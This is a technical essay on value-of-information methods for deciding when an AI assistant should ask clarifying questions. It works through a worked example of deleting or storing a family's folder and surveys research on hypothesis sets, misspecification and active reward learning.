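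Neither entropy nor confidence depends on the stakes. Multiplying every score in the archive by ten would multiply every VoI by ten, but it wouldn't change the probabilities and therefore wouldn't change the thresholds. Dong and colleagues add that designers must tune a confidence threshold separately for each task and each cost of asking.

Information gain has the advantage of needing no scores, so a system can use it before anyone knows which decisions the answers will serve. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) uses it to place temperature sensors in a building, where the aim is to know the temperature everywhere rather than to choose a particular action. Under weak assumptions, choosing sensors one at a time by information gain is also guaranteed to give near-optimal results, a guarantee that VoI lacks. An assistant that has just met a family and expects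 to do many unknown jobs for it is more like the building's engineers than an assistant about to delete a folder, which already knows what decision the answer will serve.

### What asking costs

Dong and colleagues define the cost of a question as the user's time and effort. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user set separate costs for reading a question, writing an answer and receiving the wrong action. Delay is also a cost. Suppose the drive is nearly full, the family won't reply until morning, and every action will be worth 1.5 points less by then. If the interruption costs 0.5 points, asking about records costs 2 in total and has a net value of 0.8, so the assistant should ask. If the message would interrupt a job interview and the interruption costs 2 points, the total rises to 3.5. That exceeds the 2.8 points the answer is worth, so the assistant should move the files without asking.

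If asking a question subtracts less than 1.2 points, all three questions in the table are worth asking, and the one about records is the best. If it subtracts more than 2.8, none of them is. If it subtracts 2, an assistant that chose the question with the highest information gain, and only then checked whether it was worth asking, would pick the one about space, find a net value of −0.8, and act without asking. It would miss the net gain of 0.8 points available from the question about records.

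The burden of a question also depends on how many came before it. If the first question of the day has a burden of 1 point and each later one has a burden 1 point higher than the last, the question about records is worth asking first or second but not third. A question may also make people less willing to answer the next one, as happened with Soares's programmers. If asking today raises the chance that the family will ignore a later question by 0.1, and that later question has a net value of 1.8 points, asking today loses another 0.18 points in expectation. Asking more general questions can reduce the burden. If the same table applied to ten folders, one answer about records would be worth 28 points for a single interruption.

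The cost of a question can depend on the thing that is uncertain. Krause and Guestrin (2014), in *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models*, give the example of a medical test whose danger depends on the patient's illness. In the archive, a question about old letters might cost 0.5 under H1 and H2 but 5 under H3, because a family that values its privacy would dislike finding that the assistant had looked. The expected cost would then be 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.4, leaving "Does privacy matter?" with a net value of only 0.2. Krause and Guestrin also allow for a fixed budget instead of a cost per question. If the family will answer three questions a week without minding, asking one uses up a chance to ask another.

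Subtracting the cost in step 7 assumes what Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton call the delta property in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (2013, first presented in 1991). Under this property, if every outcome of a gamble improves by the same amount, the certain payment that a person would accept in place of the gamble rises by that amount too. This is a reasonable approximation when the cost is a minute of someone's time, but a large enough cost could change a person's attitude to risk. Sometimes regret and the cost of asking have no common unit. For such cases, Chen, Javdani and colleagues (2015), in *Submodular Surrogates for Value of Information*, minimize the cost of asking subject to a limit on regret, which avoids converting one into the other.

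The value of acting without asking should also account for the fact that people can object afterwards. Suppose the assistant moves the files, and the family complains only under H3, where it would much rather have had them deleted. The assistant then deletes them, but loses 1 point for the complaint. Acting first now has an expected score of 0.6 × 8 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 9 = 8.2 instead of 6.8, and the value of asking about records falls by half, from 2.8 to 1.4. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues include such corrections in their calculation, and find that asking often has no advantage when corrections carry a small penalty. This depends on choosing a first action that the family can still reverse, and deletion can't be reversed.

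### Looking only one question ahead

The procedure calculates each question's value as if the assistant would act right after the answer. Heckerman and colleagues note that this is inconsistent, because the assistant then runs the procedure again and may ask another question. This inconsistency can make the assistant stop asking questions too early.

Suppose a couple want their photographs in albums. Each partner is equally likely to prefer sorting by date or by event, independently of the other. The assistant must make either one shared album or two separate ones. It scores 1 for a shared album if their preferences match or for separate albums if they differ, and 0 otherwise. Without asking, its expected score is 0.5. Asking one partner doesn't help, because the other is still equally likely to match or differ, so each question alone is worth 0. Asking both guarantees a score of 1, so the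 two questions together are worth 0.5. If each question lowers the score by 0.1, asking both has a net value of 0.3, but an assistant that evaluates the questions one at a time finds a net value of −0.1 for each, asks neither, and guesses.

The albums are a small version of a problem in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010). In a version with 1,024 options numbered in binary, ten questions each ask for one binary digit of the right option's number, but a hidden switch determines whether all ten replies are reversed. Another question reveals the switch, so eleven questions are enough to find the option. But a digit gives no information about the option until the assistant knows the switch, and the switch alone gives none either. An assistant that looks only one question ahead, whether it maximizes VoI or its information about the option,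 therefore asks "Is it option 1?", then "Is it option 2?", and needs about 512 questions on average. Golovin and colleagues prove that, with n hypotheses, looking one question ahead can take on the order of n/log n times as many questions as the optimum.

Information gain about the option and the switch together would work well here, since every digit then counts as a full bit. But Golovin and colleagues give another case in which trying to identify the exact hypothesis fails. In their example, only one of n hypotheses calls for a different action, and each question tests a single hypothesis. All the questions look equally informative, so the system may need n/2 of them on average when one would be enough.

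Unreliable measurements cause a similar problem. In an example from *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization* (2009), a system must choose between an item of known value and one that is probably worse. A single measurement of the uncertain item is too noisy to be worth taking, so the system stops, although several in a row would be worthwhile. Similarly, one lukewarm comment from a family may not change a decision that five such comments would reverse.

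Krause and Guestrin trace these failures to the fact that VoI isn't submodular, meaning it lacks the kind of diminishing returns that HEC's guarantee depends on. With diminishing returns, picking the best observation at each step would achieve at least 63% of the value of the best set of the same size. VoI has no such guarantee because it may take several observations to justify a change of action. In the archive, for example, the two questions about albums are worth nothing separately but 0.5 together. Questions can also overlap, as the records and privacy questions do. They are worth 2.8 and 1.6 separately but only 2.8 together.

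### Planning several questions

The exact remedy is to value every possible course of questioning. Let W be the expected score from a belief if the assistant asks and acts as well as possible from then on. W is the larger of the best score from acting now and the best score from asking another question. The score from asking a question is the average of W over the beliefs that its replies would produce, minus the deduction for asking. For the albums, this gives 0.8, the perfect score of 1 minus 0.2 for two questions. But ten questions can be asked in more than 3.6 million orders, before counting the different replies. Krause and Guestrin show that even choosing the best fixed set of questions is intractable in general, although they give efficient methods for some simple structures, such as a chain of unknowns in which each depends directly only on its neighbours.

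Heckerman and colleagues suggest a method that takes less computation. If no single question has a positive net value, the system ranks the questions by net value and then values the top two together, the top three together, and so on. If any of these sets is worth more than it costs, the system asks the top question and starts again. This solves the album problem, because the pair has a net value of 0.3. The method can still fail if irrelevant questions rank first. Four irrelevant questions that cost 0.09 each would rank above the two useful ones, which cost 0.1 each, and the first set to include both useful questions would cost 0.56, more than the 0.5 it is worth.

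For large sets of questions, Heckerman and colleagues treat each reply as adding to or subtracting from the evidence for an action, and use a normal curve to estimate the chance that the total will change the decision. This shortcut assumes that the replies are independent of each other once the right action is fixed. The album replies are not independent in this way, and neither carries any evidence on its own, so the shortcut would value the pair at zero. Heckerman and colleagues merge dependent replies into one, but the system has to know which replies to merge.

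Golovin and colleagues replace VoI with a different measure of progress. Their algorithm, EC², is the forerunner of HEC for cases where decision regions don't overlap. It works the same way, except that its hyperedges are links between two hypotheses that have different best actions. The albums example has four equally likely hypotheses and four links, each with weight 1/16. One partner's answer eliminates two hypotheses and leaves one link, so the first question removes three-quarters of the weight even though its VoI is zero. EC²'s guarantee is similar to HEC's and needs the same correction.

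Chen and colleagues extend EC² to overlapping regions by running a version of it for each action and stopping when any one version has removed all its links. They tested their method on a real conservation problem with eight possible reasons why a whooping crane population was failing to breed and seven ways of managing it. The method needed clearly fewer tests than one-step VoI. In a short robot task like the one used to test HEC, one-step VoI again did about as well. Heckerman and colleagues also cite a 1968 study in which looking only one step ahead only slightly reduced the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. Looking one question ahead is therefore often good enough when a single answer can change the decision, as it can in the archive.

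EC² and its successors find an efficient order for the questions, but they don't check whether asking is worthwhile. If each question about the albums carried a penalty of 0.3, asking both would lose 0.6 to gain 0.5, so the assistant should guess. EC² would ask both anyway, because it stops only when no links remain. A system could use EC² to choose the next question but compare the value of the whole sequence with its total penalty before asking anything.

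## Building a set of value hypotheses that leaves out nothing important

Every calculation so far has used the three hypotheses in the table. Suppose the assistant's designers never thought of H2, so the assistant considers only H1, with probability 0.75, and H3, with probability 0.25. Deletion is best under both, so the EVPI is 0 and the assistant deletes the folder without asking. If the family does care about its records, deletion scores 48 points lower than moving the files. The assistant can't detect this risk from its calculations, because deletion gets the maximum score of 10 under every hypothesis it considers.

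If H2 is restored with probability e, and H1 stays three times as likely as H3, the expected score is again 10 − 50e for deletion and 6.5 + 1.5e for cold storage. An assistant that can't ask should therefore delete the folder until e reaches 3.5/51.5, about 6.8%. Up to that point, asking whether records matter is worth 48e, the probability that H2 is true times the loss that the question would prevent. If asking lowers the score by 1 point, it is worthwhile once e passes 1/48, about 2.1%.

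| Probability of H2 | Best action without asking | Value of asking about records | Best choice if asking costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Delete | 0 | Delete |
| 1% | Delete | 0.48 | Delete |
| 3% | Delete | 1.44 | Ask |
| 5% | Delete | 2.40 | Ask |
| 10% | Move | 3.15 | Ask |
| 20% | Move | 2.80 | Ask |

When H2's probability is between 2.1% and 6.8%, it is too low to change what the assistant would do without asking, but high enough to justify a question. A designer who drops every hypothesis below 5% to keep the list short would therefore drop some that are worth asking about.

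Dropping a hypothesis is also hard to undo, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero. If the family mentions its tax papers, H2 becomes more likely if e was 0.001, but not if e was 0.

### Limiting the set by its effect on the decision

Nobody can list everything that people might value, but the assistant needs only the hypotheses that could change what it does. It can find them with the calculation used for H2. Suppose the current best action is also best under every hypothesis except a new one, where it would have regret r. A question that reliably reveals whether the new hypothesis is true is then worth r times the probability of that hypothesis, as long as the assistant would still take the current action without asking. If asking loses c points, the question is worth asking when the probability exceeds c/r. When c is 1, a hypothesis under which deletion would lose 4 points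 has to be more than 25% likely to justify a question, while one under which deletion would lose 480 points has to be only about 0.2% likely.

The search can therefore start from the action the assistant is about to take:

1. Find the best action under the current belief.
2. Look for things people might care about that would make this action a serious mistake. Someone may need the papers for a tax inspection, or an aunt may have stored the only copy of her novel in the folder.
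3. Discard those that conflict with the evidence. If the folder holds nothing but installers for old printers, it doesn't hold a novel.
4. Group the rest by the action they call for. For each group, add up probability times regret and compare the total with the cost of asking.
5. If the new hypotheses change the best action, start again, because different hypotheses would make the new action a mistake.

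The last step matters because each action has its own dangers. Once the assistant prefers cold storage, the aunt's novel is safe, but some families would see any copy held by an outside company as a breach of trust.

The assistant has to group the hypotheses before it compares the value of asking with the burden of asking. For example, there might be twenty reasons to keep the folder, each with a probability of 0.5% and the same scores as H2. Asking about any one of them is worth only 0.24 points, so an assistant that checked them one at a time would discard them all. Together they have a probability of 10%, which is enough to make cold storage the better default. One question that covers all twenty, such as "Would you miss anything in here?", is worth 3.15 points.

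Hypotheses that call for the same action can also share one row of the table. H1 and H3 become a single hypothesis that scores 10 for deletion and 6.5 for storage, the average of their scores weighted by their probabilities. This merged row gives exact results for the question "Do records matter?" because the answer doesn't distinguish H1 from H3. The results would be wrong for "Does privacy matter?", whose answer does distinguish them, or if the assistant could also sell the disks. The assistant should therefore keep the original rows and merge them only for a particular calculation.

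Roboticists have applied a similar idea to missing facts. The planner in *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026) generates only hypotheses relevant to its current instruction, such as whether an object exists or what an untried action would do. It pairs each hypothesis with an action that would check it. An AI would usually check a hypothesis about values by asking a person.

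The probability is the weakest part of the search, because there are no statistics on how many old folders contain an aunt's only novel. A rough estimate is often enough, since the assistant only needs to know whether the probability is above or below about 2%, but people are poor at telling a 1% chance from a 4% chance.

### What counts as plausible

One possible standard is fit with the evidence. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) define the ε-optimal set as all the functions whose average error on data like the training data is at most a small number ε. The training data give no reason to prefer any of these functions, so they argue that a learner's belief should spread across the whole set. To make the set manageable, they collect unlabelled examples from the setting where the system will be used, and treat functions that make the same predictions on all of them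 as one. For the assistant, two accounts of the family would count as one if they sorted every file on this drive the same way. Grouping accounts by the action they recommend would merge more of them, since two accounts can sort the files differently and still recommend the same action.

Choosing hypotheses only by how well they fit people's behavior lets in too many. If the family has deleted three large videos, and happened to do so on Tuesdays, "they want large files gone" and "they want things deleted on Tuesdays" fit equally well. Ruling out the second takes some knowledge of what people usually care about, which a language model can supply. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) had GPT-5.2 read a description of a robot's task and judge which features a typical person would consider necessary for doing it safely and successfully. A feature is a measurable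 aspect of the situation, such as the distance between the robot's hand and a laptop. Four of the eight features in their simulation were distractions, such as the distance to an apple. With this filter, the robot still learned at least as well as robots that asked about features at random.

However, the simulated person in that experiment gave the distractions no weight, so the test couldn't show what happens when a filter removes something a person cares about. A filter based on the typical person is most likely to fail people with unusual wishes. It would probably keep records and privacy on the assistant's list but drop a widow's wish to leave the folders in her husband's odd order.

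A set of hypotheses can also be too wide. Suppose the assistant gives every folder a 3% chance of holding something irreplaceable. Each question is then worth 1.44 points, more than the 1 point lost by asking it, so the assistant asks about all two hundred folders. If the true chance is 0.1%, each question is worth only about 0.05 points, and the family soon stops reading them. Merker and colleagues limit their list partly because people give worse answers when faced with many candidate features. They also limit it to reduce computation, because their method considers every combination of features that a person might have neglected. There are 16 combinations for four features, 256 for eight and over a million for twenty.

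Some decision rules can also stop an assistant with a wide set of hypotheses from acting. An assistant that averages over its hypotheses can always act, because improbable disasters carry little weight. But a rule that requires an action to be acceptable under every remaining hypothesis, like the stopping rule for decision regions, may never be satisfied if each action would be disastrous under at least one of them. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe the extreme case, in which a system can't exclude any reward function because it assumes nothing about how people's behaviour reflects their values. Whatever policy it follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy under any reward function. If scores could range from −40 to 10, the largest possible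 regret would be 50, so every policy, including doing nothing, would risk a regret of at least 25. A later section considers rules that guard against the worst case.

### Choosing features by hand

Designers most often build the hypothesis set from a list of features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a paper on teaching robots, uses the standard form, in which the reward for a state is w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₖφₖ. Each φ measures a feature, and each w is a weight the robot has to learn. Every choice of weights is a value hypothesis. The features may come from a designer, a learning algorithm or a language model, and the paper takes them as given.

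A set of hypotheses built by weighting features contains infinitely many hypotheses but can still omit the one that matters. With features for "space freed" and "copies held by outsiders", the assistant could represent every trade-off between tidiness and privacy, but no choice of weights would produce H2, because neither feature depends on whether a file is a record. The method's advantage is that the list of features is short enough for a person to read and object to.

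### Features that demonstrations leave unsettled

Merker and colleagues start from a list of features and look for those whose importance to a person isn't clear from their demonstrations. Suppose someone guides a robot arm several times as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. They always keep the cup upright, but only sometimes keep it away from a laptop. Either they don't care about the laptop, or they care but were concentrating on the coffee. The demonstrations fit both hypotheses equally well, and the difference matters when the robot works alone.

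The ASQ system measures how much each feature varies from one demonstration to the next. The same amount of variation can be high for one feature and low for another, so the system first simulates many robots, some that optimize the feature and some that ignore it, and records the typical variation in each group. It then finds the set of neglected features that best explains the variation in the real demonstrations, tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle them, and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. When it learns the weights, it relies on the new demonstrations for the features it named and on the old ones for the rest.

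In simulation, each learner began with ten demonstrations that neglected one or two features and then received up to five more. ASQ generally learned the person's reward function faster than methods that asked about randomly chosen features, although its lead depended on which features were missing. Merker and colleagues then tested the requests on 12 people with a real robot arm. Each person gave demonstrations under three conditions: after a bare request, after watching the robot act on what it had learned so far, and after an explanation that named the neglected feature. On a scale where the full range of possible results is 1, the new demonstrations improved the learned reward function by an average of 0.021 after the explanation, but worsened it by an average of 0.018 after the bare request and 0.016 after watching the robot.

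The gain is small. The explanation always named the right feature, so the study tested the request but not whether the system could detect the missing feature. The gain also depended on how the system weighted the demonstrations. Without the weighting, the explanation condition scored −0.017, and when the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. The explanation mainly justified assuming that people had attended to the named feature. Their own reports support that assumption, while people who had only watched the robot often misjudged which feature it had missed.

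ASQ can find a feature that the person neglected, but not one missing from the list. If the assistant had a feature for "is a scanned document" and saw the family keep some scans and delete others, it could ask about scans. Without that feature, it would see only that the family kept some files of various sizes and deleted others.

### Training models to disagree

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, deals with the problem in the tank fable without needing a list of features. They give a real example from medicine. In one collection of chest X-rays, many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in place to treat it. A classifier can learn to recognize the drain and then do badly on patients who haven't been treated yet.

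DivDis trains a neural network with several outputs, or heads, each a separate classifier. All the heads must label the training data correctly. On unlabelled examples from the new setting, the method pushes each pair of heads towards statistically independent predictions. Rewarding disagreement alone would let one head reverse all of another's answers while relying on the same feature. The method then finds the new examples on which the heads disagree most, has a person label a few, and keeps the head that gets the most right.

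In one test, every waterbird in the training photographs appeared against water and every landbird against land, so a classifier could get a perfect score on them by looking only at the background. Lee and colleagues measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. DivDis, with two heads, reached 82.4%, while two networks trained separately, with the same step for choosing between them, reached 36.0%. A person's labels were therefore of little use until the system had a second hypothesis to choose. With four labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two methods that retrained a network on 128 labels.

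DivDis needs unlabelled examples that fit one concept but not the other, such as waterbirds on land. If every record on the family's drive were also a small file, no head could learn to distinguish "keep records" from "keep small files". DivDis doesn't always outperform other methods. On a set of celebrity faces in which the misleading pattern had exceptions, its accuracy in the worst group was 55.0%, against 81.1% for a method called JTT. JTT needed group labels to reach that figure, and fell to 40.6% when tuned without them. DivDis also chooses its questions by how much the heads disagree, regardless of whether the disagreement affects any decision. Its hypotheses are rules for labelling pictures, so someone would still have to score the actions before using them for a choice like the family's.

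### Proposing goals in conversation

A language model can propose hypotheses in words. *Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that keeps a list of possible goals, such as "I want cocoa" and "I want noodles", and revises it during the conversation. To judge how well a goal explains a remark, the system has a language model play a person with that goal and calculates how likely the model would be to make the remark. The system then uses Bayes' rule to turn these likelihoods into a probability for each goal. The language model also proposes new goals and removes those that no longer make sense. The system also drops any goal that remains the least likely for several rounds.

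The list begins with a single entry, the "Unspecified Goal", for which the model simulates a person with no stated goal. If the user says "I'd like something refreshing", that remark is more likely to come from a person with no stated goal than from someone who wants cocoa or noodles. The unspecified goal therefore ranks highest, so the system prompts the model for new proposals. The system takes no action until a proposal fits better.

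Ma and colleagues checked whether this extra entry would make the system worse at identifying the right goal, using multiple-choice questions with four rewordings of each of the five answers as the goals. The better of two models matched a remark to the right goal 94.4% of the time without the entry and 93.2% with it. They then tested the whole system on ten shopping tasks and five household tasks in a simulated home, with a language model playing the user. Human raters preferred its results to those of a version that asked a language model to pick the most likely goal instead of calculating probabilities. But their ratings showed no significant improvement over a version that kept no list of goals and just acted on the conversation. Ratings by a language model did show an improvement in the shopping tasks. There were only 13 human ratings for shopping and 19 for the household tasks, and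 the raters didn't see the conversations.

This is weak evidence that an explicit list improves ordinary shopping. The case for a list rests more on situations like the family's, where a mistake is serious and the system has to calculate whether a question is worth asking. An assistant that only reads the conversation has no probability for H2 to use in that calculation.

*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) uses a similar two-step process to explain how people guess each other's goals. Its model draws candidate goals from cues in the scene, then keeps those that would make the person's actions sensible. In one test, people spelled out words, and a computer could check every possible English word for comparison. There is no way to do this for values, so a goal that the cues don't suggest is never evaluated. A language model that proposes goals from a transcript can miss goals for the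 same reason. A later section covers the hypothesis lists that language-model agents use when deciding whether to ask for clarification.

### Noticing that no hypothesis fits

When the set lacks the right hypothesis, people's behaviour may look irrational under all the others. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) use this as a warning sign in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*. They adopt a common model of human choice, in which a person with values h chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(β × U(a, h)). Here β measures how reliably the person picks good actions. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at high β the person almost always picks the best action. Most systems fix β in advance, but Bobu and colleagues estimate it together with the hypothesis. If the best estimate of β is low under every hypothesis,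 they conclude that the set is missing something.

Suppose the assistant considers only H1 and H3, and sees the family move a folder with the table's scores to cold storage. With β fixed at 1, a family that fits H1 would do this with probability 0.12, and a family that fits H3 with probability 0.0003. The move therefore raises the assistant's probability for H1 from 0.75 to 0.999. The assistant will delete the next such folder, even though the family just chose not to delete this one.

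The result changes if it also estimates β. Under H1, the value of β that best explains the move is 0.14, which gives cold storage a probability of 0.38, barely above the one in three of a random choice. Under H3, the best value is 0, which makes the choice completely random. If the family moves three more folders in the same way, both estimates stay the same, but chance becomes a less credible explanation with each move. Under H2, every one of these moves would have been nearly certain.

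Bobu and colleagues tested the idea with a robot arm that carried a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's hypotheses covered how efficiently it moved and how far it was from the table and from a laptop. When 12 people showed it how to avoid the laptop, 10 of the demonstrations gave the right hypothesis a high β. When people showed it how to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which none of its hypotheses covered, β was low under every hypothesis.

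In a separate study, another 12 people pushed the arm to correct it while it moved. When a correction concerned something the robot couldn't represent, the robot ended up significantly closer to the behaviour people wanted if it estimated β than if it kept β constant. When it could represent the correction, the two methods did equally well. Participants also reported less need to undo what the robot had wrongly learned when it estimated β.

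The warning fails if a feature on the list is correlated with the missing one. In another round of demonstrations, some people who were protecting their clothes from the coffee also kept the cup well away from the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Similarly, if the family's important papers are all small files, an assistant with a feature for size will judge the family's choices perfectly rational. It will conclude that they want large files gone, and will misjudge small files that don't matter and large ones that do. More varied evidence can help separate the two features. Bobu and colleagues add that richer hypothesis sets make the problem harder to detect, because some hypothesis will explain almost any single action, and it takes a long record of actions to show that no hypothesis explains them all.

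Bobu and colleagues suggest that, after the warning, a robot working with a person on a joint task could stop and ask for clarification, while a robot carrying out its own task could ignore the correction and continue. Ignoring the correction stops the robot from learning something false, but also discards the best evidence that a value is missing. The system also can't give a warning until it has observed some behaviour. In the example at the start of this section, the assistant deletes the folder before it has seen the family do anything, so it would have had to look for H2 in advance.

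### Separating values from mistakes

A low β can also mean that the people are careless. If a family keeps a folder of old papers for ten years and never opens it, the papers may matter to them, or the family may want to throw the papers out and keep putting it off. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that no amount of observation alone can settle which explanation is right.

They describe a person by two unknowns, a reward function and a planner. The planner is whatever process turns the reward function into behaviour, including all its biases. A system observes only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects them, since a planner can produce that behaviour whatever the rewards are. Even a complete record of what the family does in every situation would therefore be compatible with every possible account of what it wants.

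Scientists usually deal with too many explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function, and show that it doesn't help here. Among the simplest explanations of the family's behaviour are these:

- The family wants nothing and just behaves as it does.
- The family wants to do exactly what it does at each moment, and never makes a mistake.
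- The family wants to avoid everything it does, and fails every time.

The proof starts by running the simplest explanation of any kind to produce the family's behaviour. A few more instructions turn that behaviour into any of the three explanations above, so none of them can be much longer than the simplest. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives one in which the family hates its records and reliably works against its own wishes. This reversed explanation predicts the same behaviour and is almost exactly as simple, so simplicity can't rule it out.

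The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single letter stands for the sensible explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the absurd ones. It would have to specify every human bias in detail, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. People's judgements of what is rational vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked, so these details don't follow from behaviour either.

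Asking the family doesn't solve the problem, because their answer is also behaviour. The self-defeating family would also say "Yes, we want to keep those." If the assistant gave H2 and its reversed version equal probability, they would stay equally probable whatever the family answered. The EVPI would stay high, but every question meant to reduce it would have a VoI of zero.

In practice, everyone rules out the reversed family without thinking about it. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this takes an assumption about people, which they call a normative assumption, and that no amount of data can replace it. They note that people often agree about one another's wishes and mistakes, and infer that people must share such assumptions. The methods above also depend on assumptions about people. Bobu and colleagues assume that people tend to choose what is good by their own values, and Merker and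 colleagues assume that people attend to whatever the robot has just asked them about. Both assumptions are reasonable, but a designer should write them down, because the set of value hypotheses is incomplete unless it covers both what the family wants and how its words and actions relate to what it wants.

### Keeping some probability for "none of these"

Since no list will be complete, an assistant could set aside some probability for "none of these". Ma and colleagues' unspecified goal serves this purpose. So does a variable in Bobu and colleagues' system for learning from corrections, which records whether any of the system's features can explain what the person just did. The less likely it is that they can, the less the robot learns from the correction. In both systems, a surprising remark or push can raise the probability of "none of these", so the system doesn't have to choose the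 least bad hypothesis.

The entry gains probability only if the listed hypotheses fit badly, so, like the estimate of β, it can fail to reveal that a hypothesis is missing. When someone who wants tea asks for "something hot," the cocoa hypothesis fits the request well enough that a system like Ma and colleagues' might not propose tea.

The "none of these" hypothesis also has no scores, since nobody can say how good deletion would be for a family whose values are unknown. To calculate what a question is worth, the assistant would need stand-in scores. Suppose it has H1 and H3 in the usual ratio and gives "none of these" a probability of 5%. If it assumes that deletion would then score −40 and storage 8, the calculation is the same as for H2 at 5%, and finding out is worth 2.4 points. If it assumes that deletion would score 10, as it does under both listed hypotheses, finding out is worth nothing.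 Whether the assistant asks therefore depends on the stand-in scores. A cautious designer could give low scores to irreversible actions, because a mistake about an unknown value does the most harm when it is permanent. This would favour storage over deletion even if nobody had thought of records.

Finally, the entry doesn't help the assistant choose a question. Asking "Does privacy matter?" would distinguish H1 from H3 but wouldn't reveal the aunt's novel. An open question such as "Is there anything in this folder you would be sorry to lose?" might. The procedure for calculating a question's value requires a list of possible replies, which the assistant can't write in advance for an open question, but it can group the replies into "nothing" and "something" and use the stand-in scores to decide whether to ask. If the reply is "something", the family can supply the missing hypothesis, provided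 they remember what is in the folder.

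## Choosing questions when learning a reward function

The assistant can work out the value of every question about the archive because it has only three hypotheses and three actions. A robot learning how someone wants it to drive may have thousands of candidate reward functions, and each of its actions changes what it can do next. Researchers call choosing questions in this setting active reward learning. By 2011 they had a rule that measured how much an answer would improve the robot's behaviour, but it took a lot of computing, and many later systems used rules that measured only uncertainty about the reward function. Much of the work since then has tried to take account of how an answer would affect what the robot does, without needing too much computing.

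### The learning loop

A typical system works like this:

1. It holds a belief over reward functions, often as probabilities for different weights on a list of features.
2. It chooses a question. It might ask a person to compare two trajectories (complete sequences of states and actions, such as two ways of overtaking a lorry), to rate a short clip, to say what they would do in a given state, or to demonstrate the task from a given starting point.
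3. It updates the belief by Bayes' rule. Most systems use the model of human choice described earlier, in which β measures how reliably people pick the better option.
4. It asks again or stops. When it stops, it plans the policy with the highest expected return, meaning the total reward that the policy collects, usually with later rewards counting for less.

If only the reward function is uncertain, the robot can do the planning in step 4 once, using the average of the possible reward functions weighted by probability, instead of once for each reward function. This works because a policy's expected return equals its return under that average, a fact Cohn, Durfee and Singh (2011) use in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents*. The bottom row of the archive table is an average of this kind. Step 2 is harder because the robot has to consider what it would do after every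 possible reply to every possible question.

### Questions that nobody can answer

Volume removal was a popular selection rule in the late 2010s. When a person gives reply r to question q, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each hypothesis h by p(r | q, h). Before the system rescales the results to add up to 1, their total has fallen from 1 to p(r | q). Volume removal picks the question with the largest expected fall, which is

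Σᵣ p(r | q) × (1 − p(r | q)) = 1 − Σᵣ p(r | q)².

A question with two options can score at most 0.5, which it reaches when both replies are equally likely. Unfortunately, a question offering two identical options always gets this top score, as Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Asking Easy Questions*, because both replies are then equally likely. In the archive example, asking the family to choose between two indistinguishable storage companies would score 0.5, while "Do records matter?" would score only 0.32.

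Their main example is a household robot that clears plates from a table and doesn't know how fast its user wants it to move. Any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second is equally likely. Volume removal asks whether the user would prefer 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second, because a correct answer would rule out half the range. But nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

Bıyık and colleagues recommend information gain instead, and they write it in a form that shows why it helps:

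information gain = H(r | q) − Σₕ p(h) × H(r | q, h).

Here H is entropy. The first term is the robot's uncertainty about what the person will reply. The second is the person's own uncertainty about what to reply, averaged over the hypotheses. A good question therefore has an answer that the robot can't predict but the person can give with confidence. If the two options are identical, both terms are 1 bit, so the gain is zero.

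The difference is large in the plates example. Suppose the user loses one point for every metre per second by which the robot misses their preferred speed, and β is 1. A user who prefers to go faster than 5.1 would pick 5.1 over 4.9 only 55% of the time, so the answer provides about 0.007 bits of information. A choice between 2 and 8 metres per second provides about 0.76 bits. Volume removal gives both questions the top score of 0.5.

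Volume removal had worked in practice because the question with the top score, which is useless, is hard to find. Programs usually missed it and chose a more informative one nearby. Letting people reply "about equal" also stops identical options from getting the top score, although choosing questions by information gain still led to faster learning in simulations with that reply available.

Bıyık and colleagues tested both rules on people, with 15 participants in two simulated tasks and 12 in a task with a real robot arm. Each participant answered 15 questions from each rule in a random order, without knowing which rule had produced which question. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks, and in the two simulations they also preferred the behaviour that the robot learned from those questions. This is better evidence than most research in this area offers,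 because studies usually use computers to simulate the answers. However, the information-gain rule can only identify easy questions if its model of the person is accurate, and the researchers say that some uses may need an extra term that makes questions easier still. One such term favours pairs of trajectories that differ mainly in a single feature.

They also subtract a cost from each question's information gain and stop when no question's gain exceeds its cost. The cost has to be in bits, and there is no obvious way to decide how many bits a minute of someone's time is worth. They prove that this stopping rule is optimal, but the proof compares stopping only with lists of questions fixed in advance, not with plans in which the next question depends on the last answer. Suppose a family is 90% likely to want the usual arrangement for its photographs, and otherwise wants one of 1,024 unusual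 arrangements, all equally likely. Each question costs 0.5 bits. The best first question, whether they want the usual arrangement, gains only 0.47 bits, so the system stops. But after a "no", ten further questions could each gain a full bit. A plan that includes them has an expected net gain of 0.47 − 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.47 bits.

### Measuring the improvement in the policy

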